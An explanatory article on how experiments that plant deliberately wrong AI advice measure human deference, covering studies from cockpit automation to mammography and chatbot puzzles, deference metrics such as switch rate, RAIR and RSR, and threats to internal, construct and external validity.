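# Validity problems in experiments that plant faulty AI advice to measure human deference

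## How experiments with planted AI errors work

Experiments with planted AI errors measure how people respond to wrong advice from an AI system. Participants work through a series of tasks, such as quiz questions or medical images, with advice that comes, or appears to come, from an AI system. Some pieces of advice are planted errors, which the experimenter has written, prompted, altered or selected and knows in advance to be wrong. Deference means giving the AI's answer because the AI gave it. Researchers usually report a deference rate, which is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the participant's final answer matches that advice.

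People cite these rates in arguments about human oversight, where a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. If the person accepts most of the wrong output, the check is weak. How well the experiments support that conclusion depends a good deal on their design.

Deference to wrong AI advice is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows, at the moment of use, which advice is wrong. A cancer that an image-reading system missed may not be found until years later, and many chatbot answers are never checked. Errors may also be too rare to study. If a system is wrong on 2% of mammograms, a radiologist would have to read about 600 of them to encounter 12 errors. Real errors may well fall on hard cases, where an unaided person would often go wrong too, so a person who makes the same mistake as the system has not necessarily followed it. Experimenters can break the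 link between errors and difficulty by choosing which cases get wrong advice.

### From cockpits to chatbots

The method is older than language models. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated directive without checking it or despite other evidence. The researchers called both automation bias, a term that now usually means the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants.

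*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that already had most of the parts of a present-day design. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch an error at a glance.

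Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%.) They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Over all 100 events, though, they averaged more correct responses than the group without the aid, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

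Experimenters can also keep the planted errors the same and vary another condition to see whether it changes how many mistakes people make. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, but students whose training had explained both kinds followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students given the normal training. The same report includes written scenarios set in an airplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. These scenarios gave the automated and the other information equal prominence to test whether people overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it.

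The advice in those studies was a short message on a panel. Experimenters now have to plant the error in the output of a language model, which writes fluent prose, gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, tabulate 18 studies and how the error got into each. The methods vary widely. In one study, an AI-generated customer profile answers a question for which it has no data. In another, on medical advice for the general public, the researchers used errors the model made on its own. Commission errors seem to dominate this newer work, since a chatbot nearly always gives an answer. Omission errors remain important in medical imaging, where software can fail to mark a tumour.

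### Building the experiment

Researchers first choose questions with known answers, so they can tell which advice is wrong. The questions also need to be hard enough that people have some use for advice. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. When they tried the questions on 90 students who had no advice, the students averaged 47% correct, and accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%.

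Next the researchers need wrong advice and must decide how much of it to give. Jones and colleagues instructed a language model to argue for an assigned answer in a text conversation of up to five minutes. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time in one group, half of the time in another and never in the third. Other experimenters use a single error rate, but the rates differ widely. Skitka's students faced errors in 12 events out of 100, while *Is That Clear?* (2026) gave each participant one correct response from a language model and two that each broke one of the task's constraints.

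Researchers also need to tell participants something about the AI. Skitka told her students explicitly that the aid was fallible. Jones and colleagues stated in the consent form that the study required some deception, which they would explain later. When no working system produces the advice, researchers call it simulated AI. Introducing it to participants as a real system is then a deception, and the result depends on participants believing it.

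Experiments also differ in when they record answers. Jones and colleagues had participants answer all 30 questions and rate their confidence, then discuss five of them with the model and answer those again. Comparing the two answers shows directly who changed their mind. But asking for a first answer also alters the situation, because participants have then already thought about the question and may want to stand by their answer. Shaw and Nave gave participants seven short reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could choose to consult, and recorded only their final answers.

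AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, some with the AI's advice on screen before they decided and some with the advice shown after a first reading. They followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when it came first, and gave up a correct first reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. The order seems to have made little difference, though the first figure may include readings that would have been wrong anyway.

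A participant whose final answer matches wrong AI advice may have given that answer anyway. To account for this, experiments use a no-AI baseline, which records how participants do on the same items without AI advice. Skitka had little need for a baseline for her wrong directives, since few people would respond to a gauge that shows nothing unusual unless something told them to. A baseline matters more for quiz questions. The 90 students who tried out the questions for Jones and colleagues chose the wrong option 53% of the time with no advice.

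In each puzzle Shaw and Nave used, one wrong answer comes quickly to mind, and they planted that answer as the chatbot's error. Participants who consulted the chatbot on a puzzle where it was wrong gave its answer 79.8% of the time, but some of them would have given that answer unaided. Shaw and Nave therefore had 121 of their 359 participants work without the chatbot.

The same people can also provide the baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's mark. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Readers may remember the images, so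 Pesapane's team left at least a month between sessions.

Finally, the researchers debrief participants by telling them what was false. Jones and colleagues promised a debriefing in advance, and Shaw and Nave held one after each session.

### Producing the error

Some researchers write the error by hand. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents in breast imaging, each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate and one with an intentionally wrong one. Researchers can also edit a model's real text. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 44 physicians received either unaltered suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious clinical errors in three of six cases. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with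 Conversational Language Models* (2026), the researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a model's responses across three everyday tasks to imitate invented facts or outdated knowledge. Writing errors by hand gives researchers the most control, but the errors reflect what an experimenter thinks a plausible AI mistake looks like, and a real system may go wrong in other ways.

Pesapane's team took a real model's recommendations and, without telling the readers, shifted 30% of them by one category on the scale that radiologists use for mammograms. Most of the advice is therefore still typical of a real system. But the shifted cases are not the ones the model was prone to get wrong, so some wrong advice may land on an image whose correct category is obvious to any radiologist, where it is easier to catch than a natural error would be.

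An experimenter using a language model can instead give it hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave used concealed prompts to make OpenAI's GPT-4o return either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short rationale. Unlike fixed text, a model can respond to a participant's doubts, and this affects how often participants defer. Jones and colleagues found full conversations substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint that named an answer. Experiments with fixed, one-line advice may thus understate how often people defer to an assistant they can converse with. However, the experimenter loses some control over the advice when a model writes it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the model had difficulty arguing coherently for some of the false answers.

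The remaining option is to leave the model unaltered and choose items on which it fails. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six film questions chosen to be hard for people and likely to make the model Step 3.5 Flash invent an answer. Such errors are only probable until someone checks the responses. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mammography study with 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

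These errors are the most realistic, but items that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. If so, comparing them with the remaining items would exaggerate the effect of the advice. The mammography researchers avoided this problem by having the readers also interpret the same cases unaided. Sánchez reports that readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working alone, and 39% when working with the AI.

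### A full example: mammography with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

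The readers were in three groups by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and background. The percentages are the mean share of ratings that each group got right.

| Readers | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
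| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez, like others who retell the study, writes that accuracy on wrongly advised mammograms "fell" from the first percentage to the second. This can mislead because the two columns cover different mammograms for any one reader. Nobody read any of the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The gap of about 60 points among inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, each effect is about 30 points, but if they would have rated 75% correctly, nearly the whole gap is harm.

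The correct suggestions may have helped a lot. With them, readers with five months' experience scored almost as well as readers with more than ten years. Either those mammograms were easy or the suggestions greatly helped the less experienced readers, and it is hard to tell which without a baseline.

### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity concerns whether the factor the experimenter varied caused the difference found, which here means whether the wrong suggestions alone produced the low scores. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares each reader with himself or herself. This rules out differences between readers as an explanation, but not differences between images. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder than the rest, that would explain some of the gap. The study of breast-imaging residents avoids this problem by using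 two versions of its cases, and Shaw and Nave avoid it by choosing at random whether the answer supplied for each puzzle is right or wrong. Still, the 60-point gap is so large that only an unlucky choice of images could account for most of it.

Novices scored 19.8% and experts 45.5% when given the same kind of wrong advice, which is some evidence that experience protects readers from it. But the experts' figure comes from five people and at most 60 readings, and experts would presumably have done better than novices on those images without any AI.

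Construct validity is whether a measure captures what its name says it does. Dratsch and colleagues called their finding automation bias, but the figures people quote are shares of correct ratings. Those figures count a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion and then picks another wrong category as incorrect, just like a reader who accepted the suggestion. The study of breast-imaging residents was stricter, counting automation bias only when the resident's answer matched the AI's wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues also measured more directly how far the suggestions shifted ratings. When suggestions were too high, inexperienced readers had a mean bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers. These scores are better evidence that readers followed the AI than the accuracy figures alone.

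When a participant's answer matches the faulty advice, the match doesn't show how the participant reached that answer. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies in their review record whether people relied on wrong advice, but few measure whether people doubted it or tried to check it. A match also doesn't establish automation bias, which means giving advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and for readers in that position it is not obvious how much weight would have been too much.

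External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Here the question is what the figures imply for radiologists using a real product on real patients. Sánchez doubts that the figures carry over, because the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for anyone, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use produce. On this view, the study shows that radiologists can be susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate how often it misleads them in routine screening. In that setting, a large Swedish trial found more cancers with AI support than without it.

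Results differ even between experiments on the same task. Pesapane's radiologists followed wrong advice in about a third of cases, whereas the inexperienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues misread four out of five mammograms that came with wrong advice. The two figures measure slightly different things, the readers and images differed, and Pesapane's team limited the planted errors to a single category.

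## What a deference rate counts

Pesapane's result differs from that of Dratsch and colleagues partly because the researchers counted different things. A rate of following wrong advice can be a share of all the wrong advice in the experiment, of the wrong advice that participants chose to look at, or of the cases in which participants had first given a different answer. The same behaviour can produce a figure above 60% or below 15%, depending on which of these the researchers use.

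### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose a participant counts the people in ten photographs. For each one, she gives a first count, sees an AI system's count, and then gives a final count. The AI is wrong on photographs 1 to 8 and right on 9 and 10.

| Photograph | True number | First count | AI's count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
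| 3 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 35 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 7 | 45 | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 9 | 33 | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 48 | 42 | 48 | 42 |

In photographs 1 and 2, she and the AI both mistook shop mannequins for people. The crowd in photograph 8 was too dense to count, so she typed a guess.

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice, the usual deference rate:

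Agreement with wrong advice = cases where the final answer matches the wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice

Her final count matches the AI's on photographs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so the rate is 5 out of 8, or 63%. Researchers can calculate this rate without asking for a first answer, but it includes photographs 1 and 2, where she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

The switch rate leaves those two out:

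Switch rate = cases where the participant changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls this the switch fraction and calculates it over right and wrong advice together, in an experiment where 249 people answered logic questions with AI advice. Wrong advice alone is more useful here. She at first disagreed with the AI on six of the photographs where its advice was wrong and changed to its count on three, so her switch fraction for wrong advice is 50%.

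Numerical answers allow a finer measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. On photograph 6 she moved from 50 to 65 when the AI's count was 80, which gives a weight of 0.5. Her average weight is 0.58 over the six photographs where the AI's advice was wrong and differed from her first count. Photographs 1 and 2 have no weight because the formula would divide by zero. Weight of advice measures influence, not harm. On photograph 6 the AI's count was further from the truth than her first count, yet moving towards it brought her closer to the true number.

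None of these measures distinguishes a participant who abandons a right answer from one who swaps one mistake for another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that start from whether the first answer was right:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

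Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR counts only photographs 9 and 10. She corrected herself on one of them, so her RAIR is 50%. RSR counts only photographs 3, 4 and 5. She kept her right answer on two of them and gave it up for wrong advice on the other, so her RSR is 67%.

So she agreed with wrong advice 63% of the time, switched to it 50% of the time and gave up 33% of her right answers for it. Over the eight photographs with wrong advice, she went from three right answers to two. All of these figures correctly describe her answers to the same ten photographs.

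The denominator is also a problem in real data. The radiologists in Pesapane's study gave up a correct first reading in 61 of 180 cases, but the 180 appear to be all the readings with wrong advice, including any that the radiologist had already got wrong. If 150 of the first readings were correct, for example, the radiologists gave up 41% of them, for an RSR of 59%.

### Why the measures come in pairs

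A participant who accepts all of the AI's advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and one who ignores it has the reverse, which is the reason to report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher RAIR when the AI's explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. But participants who saw examples had a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25%. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

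Overall accuracy can hide whether a person has become better at judging an AI's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy can rise because people follow right advice more often or because they get better at telling right advice from wrong. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could also see the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. These participants followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. With an AI that is right this often, following it more will often raise a person's score without any improvement in judgement.

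RAIR and RSR also have a gap, because they exclude cases where the participant's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong. In a task with two options, such as sorting reviews into genuine and deceptive ones in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), two wrong answers are always the same, so a participant can't switch from one to another. The logic questions that He and colleagues used had four options, so a participant could drop one wrong answer for another that the AI recommended. On photograph 7, the participant switched from an answer that was off by one to an answer that was off by 15. Neither measure includes this switch, although it looks like the most damaging deference in the table.

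### Matching answers that are not deference

When a participant's answer matches the faulty advice without deference, the most common reason is probably that the participant would have made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a person whom an AI persuaded to make an error and a person who could not have solved the case alone. They therefore exclude every case in which the participant's first answer agrees with the advice. If the final answer also agrees, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the same position.

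Without a first answer, researchers have to estimate the overlap from a no-AI baseline. Suppose that people choose the wrong option in a share *b* of cases when they work alone, and in a share *a* when the AI recommends it. The difference, *a* − *b*, is the net share of answers that the advice changed. It is too low as an estimate of deference, because some people who would have been wrong anyway also stopped thinking and took the AI's word. If people are equally likely to defer whatever they would have answered alone, then *a* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*, where *d* is the share who defer, and so

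*d* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

On the questions that Jones and colleagues used, *b* was 53%. If another group chose the wrong option 75% of the time after wrong advice, the advice would have changed 22% of the answers, and the estimate of deference would be 0.22 ÷ 0.47, or 47%. Both figures would be well below the headline figure of 75%. The formula's assumption is doubtful, though, because people who find a question hard are more likely to get it wrong alone and probably also more likely to rely on the AI.

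Guessing produces matches too. A participant who guesses at random will agree with half of the wrong advice on two-option questions and a quarter of it on four-option questions. Asking for an answer before showing the advice doesn't remove the problem. On a two-option question, someone whose first guess differs from the advice, and who ignores the advice and guesses again, will appear to switch to the AI's answer half of the time. To measure how much switching comes from guessing, researchers need a group that answers twice with no advice in between.

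Numerical advice can also cause anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The move from 50 to 65 on photograph 6 could be anchoring, or it could be a deliberate compromise between two uncertain counts, which is often a sensible way to use a second opinion. An experimenter can separate the AI's influence from the number's by showing another group the same number with a different label, such as a stranger's guess or the output of a random generator. If that group's estimates move just as far, the AI's authority had little effect.

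A participant with no view of her own is harder to classify. She gave the AI's answer on photograph 8 because the AI gave it, which is deference, but she had no judgement to override. A high rate made up of such cases would be evidence that the task was too hard for the participants. It would be weak evidence about whether people abandon what they know when an AI contradicts them, which is the usual worry about human oversight. Researchers can identify these cases by recording confidence along with the first answer, as Jones and colleagues did, or by letting participants answer "I don't know".

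### What a first answer solves and what it changes

If participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can compare each person's final answer with her first. A separate group without AI provides only an average, so it can't show whose answers the advice changed. RAIR, RSR, the switch rate and weight of advice all require a first answer.

Asking participants for a first answer before they see the advice may reduce the deference being measured. Earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice. Participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, request it, or wait a while for it to appear. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's reasoning did. An experiment that asks for a first answer uses one of these measures, so its deference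 rates are likely to be too low for a tool that displays its answer straight away.

He and colleagues defend the design by citing findings that people first decide on their own and only then consider whether to take a system's advice. If people work that way, the two steps do little more than record what would have happened anyway. This account is less convincing for a radiologist whose screen opens with the AI's marks already on the image, or for someone who pastes a question into a chatbot before reading it properly.

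A randomly assigned group without AI seems the better choice for measuring how a tool in its normal form affects people's answers, even though it can't show who deferred. Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice suits the narrower question of how they respond when it contradicts a judgement they have already made.

### Shaw and Nave's first study

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a separate group for comparison. In their first study, 121 participants worked alone and 238 had a chatbot available. Participants typed their answers instead of choosing from a list, so few answers should match the chatbot's by chance.

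Participants can also match the AI's wrong answer by making the same mistake on their own. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The planted errors were intuitive wrong answers like this one, and the group without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right.

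Participants with the chatbot could also choose not to use it, and they opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready. Once they had asked it, they gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time, so they asked the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all wrong-advice puzzles. Their accuracy on these puzzles, whether or not they had opened the chatbot, was 31.5%, which is 14.3 percentage points below the group without AI (the abstract gives the loss as 15 points).

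| Question | Figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| How often did participants ask a chatbot that was going to be wrong? | 52.8% | All wrong-advice puzzles |
| Once they had asked, how often did they give its wrong answer? | 79.8% | Wrong-advice puzzles on which they asked |
| How often did they both ask and give its wrong answer? | About 42% | All wrong-advice puzzles |
| How much did access to a wrong chatbot lower accuracy? | 14.3 points | All wrong-advice puzzles, compared with the group without AI |
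| How much did it lower accuracy where participants asked? | About 27 points (estimate) | Wrong-advice puzzles on which they asked |

The last figure is the 14.3 points divided by 52.8%. It assumes that an unopened chatbot has no effect on the answer, so the whole loss must come from the puzzles on which participants opened it. In the second study in the same preprint, participants who opened the chatbot once or never did not differ significantly in accuracy from people working without one, which fits this assumption.

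The 79.8% figure describes what people did once they had decided to ask. It is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had to see the advice, because participants chose when to consult the chatbot. Those who trusted AI more opened it more often and were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less. Showing everyone the advice would have exposed the more sceptical participants to the wrong answers too, which would probably have lowered the rate.

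The 79.8% may also include answers that the chatbot didn't change, because some participants may have made the intuitive mistake on their own and then opened the chatbot to check their answer. The group without AI was wrong on 54.2% of the puzzles. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally well alone, the formula above puts deference at 56% of the consulted puzzles if all their mistakes would have been the intuitive one, and at 79.8% if none would have been. The true figure is probably nearer 56%, since the puzzles are designed to draw out the intuitive mistake.

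The accuracy figures also support this. When the chatbot was wrong, participants asked it and gave its answer on about 42 of every 100 puzzles, but they got only about 14 more wrong per 100 than the group without AI. Most of the 42 would apparently have been wrong anyway. However, the 14 is a net figure. If the chatbot's odd reasoning prompted a few participants to think harder and reach the right answer, then it caused more than 14 errors among the others.

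The loss of 14.3 points and the gain on the other puzzles are the most useful of these numbers for deciding whether to make such a chatbot available. When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. It was right about half of the time, so participants with access averaged roughly 51% overall, slightly better than those without it. They were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles the chatbot got wrong rose. This is some evidence that many of them did not notice the errors.

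Shaw and Nave call following wrong answers "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They measure it by whether the participant's answer matches the chatbot's, so a participant who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning and was fooled by it counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies and report that participants followed the chatbot on 73.2% of the puzzles where they consulted it and it was wrong. On 19.7% they rejected its answer and got the puzzle right, and on 7.1% they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Some participants received feedback and money for right answers, and they rejected wrong advice more often. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gave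 the total of over 9,500 trials and then stated that people accepted faulty reasoning "a whopping 73.2 percent of the time". That figure excludes the nearly half of puzzles on which participants left the chatbot unopened, and the puzzles on which they opened it and it was right, which were about half of the others. A reader of the article would naturally take it as a share of all the trials, or at least of all those with a wrong chatbot.

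### Disagreement among researchers

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and found no agreed way to measure it. Their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, sorts the experiments by three views of what counts as appropriate reliance. Ten use what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten use the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two measure how far the technology dominates the person, whether the effect is good or bad.

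The three views can classify the same case differently. If a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer all contain the same mistake, the case is over-reliance under the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues don't count it at all. If a person starts out wrong and accepts a correction from the AI, that is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, as the reviewers tabulate it. So two papers could both report a rise in over-reliance even though people followed bad advice in one and learned from good advice in the other.

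The metrics vary just as much. Thirteen of the 22 experiments report a measure of over-reliance, eight a measure of under-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Sixteen report plain accuracy, eight report the switch fraction, and eight report the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's, right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis object that accuracy, agreement and switching can't establish by themselves whether reliance was appropriate. They left out experiments that used only such measures, so the wider literature presumably varies even more.

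Measures with the same name can use different formulas. In the review's appendix, over-reliance is the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of cases in which the first answer and the advice differed. For the ten photographs, that is 1 out of 8, or 13%. On the traditional view, over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the participant ended up agreeing with, which for the same photographs is 5 out of 8, or 63%.

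Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer before giving the advice, and four used a single step, with some doing both. This is partly because the reviewers selected studies for measures that often require a first answer. Much of the evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. The metrics also assume that each case has one right answer and that a person either takes the advice or doesn't. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often fits neither assumption. A user may keep two paragraphs of a drafted report, rewrite a third and miss a false figure in the fourth, and none of the formulas has an obvious way to score that.

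*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a more basic criticism, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance has no proper statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separately measuring how well the person can tell good recommendations from bad. Both are compared with the performance of a rational decision-maker who has the same task and information. A deference rate doesn't show whether someone follows too much wrong advice because she relies on the AI more than its record justifies, or because the information she has doesn't distinguish wrong advice from right.

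## When following wrong advice is reasonable

Overreliance means following AI advice when one should not have, and researchers can interpret "should" by outcome or by knowledge. An outcome standard counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. A knowledge standard counts it only if the person knew, or could easily have found out, something that gave her good reason to reject the advice. The two standards often give different results in experiments with planted errors, because the experimenter knows that the advice is wrong and the participant usually doesn't.

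Most researchers use the outcome standard. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts a team as over-relying when it gives up a right answer for wrong advice. This happened in 1.7% of cases where the team started out right, and the paper treats 0% as the ideal. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives a common definition that mixes the two standards by including both adopting a system's output when it is wrong and delegating to the system when that is undesirable.

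Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply the outcome standard until the result is in. By that standard, a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had bad luck chose badly. The standard can also classify identical decisions differently. If a loan officer follows an AI's recommendation to approve two identical applications and only one borrower repays, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in one case and over-relied in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where she should expect it to do better than she would. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time and is unsure of the answer makes a sensible choice by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

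The outcome standard is still needed to measure how many errors a human check lets through, because a missed cancer harms the patient even if the radiologist had good reason to trust the software. The knowledge standard helps explain why those errors get through and what to change. If radiologists are ignoring evidence in front of them, training might help. If they are following advice that any sensible person would follow, the remedy is a better system or better information about when it fails.

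### When a person and an AI disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person working alone is right with probability *p* and the AI is right with probability *q*. Their errors are independent, so the chance that one is wrong is the same whether or not the other is wrong.

| | Probability | Out of 100 questions, if *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | *pq* | 63 |
| AI right, person wrong | *q*(1 − *p*) | 27 |
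| Person right, AI wrong | *p*(1 − *q*) | 7 |
| Both wrong | (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | 3 |

If the two agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is above one half exactly when *q*(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *p*. So a person who knows nothing else should follow the AI if it is right more often than she is, and otherwise keep her own answer. In the example, the AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%.

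A participant who would get 70 of 100 questions right on her own gets 90 right if she always follows the AI. She also gives the AI's answer on all ten questions where it is wrong, so her deference rate on wrong advice is 100%. A paper that reported only those ten questions would make her look as though she had no judgement. If she rejected the AI's answer in a random half of their disagreements, her deference rate would improve to 65%, but she would get only 80 questions right.

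The rule holds even if the errors are not independent. Whenever *q* is greater than *p*, the questions that only the AI gets right outnumber those that only the person gets right, however much their errors overlap. The overlap affects only how often the AI is right when the two disagree, which could be anywhere from 75% to 100% of the time with the same *p* and *q*. The rule does assume that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

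A participant has to act on the values of *p* and *q* that she has reason to believe. Planted errors lower the AI's real accuracy without necessarily changing what she knows about it. If the experimenter makes the AI in the example wrong half the time, it will be right in only 30% of the disagreements, and she will lose points by following it. But if she had good grounds to expect the AI to be 90% accurate, she made no error of judgement in following it.

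### When she can inspect the case or check the answer

People usually know more than how accurate they and the AI are on average. Suppose the same person knows the answer to 40 of the 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, which again gives her 70 right. Her best policy is to keep her own answer on the 40 and follow the AI on the 60, which gives her 94 right. She still accepts six of the AI's ten errors, so her deference rate is 60% even under the best policy.

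Fok and Weld describe several kinds of knowledge that can help people judge when to rely on a system. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but errs on snowy landscapes, so they override it there. Someone who knows that an AI rarely raises a false alarm can accept its positive findings and check the negative ones carefully.

Being able to check the answer makes a bigger difference. Fok and Weld use the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through. With only a yes or no, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it in moments, and accepting a path that runs through a wall would be careless by either standard. (A bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one, so she can fully check only one of the two answers.)

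Experiments with planted errors differ greatly in how well participants can check the advice. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were always right, so following a wrong directive was overreliance by the knowledge standard too. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study could have checked many of the puzzle answers with a little arithmetic: if the ball costs ten cents and the bat a dollar more, the total is $1.20. Radiologists can inspect a mammogram, but they can't confirm its correct category on the spot. A novice who has just seen ten correct suggestions is much more like the person in the table, because she has little to judge by except how often she and the AI tend to be right.

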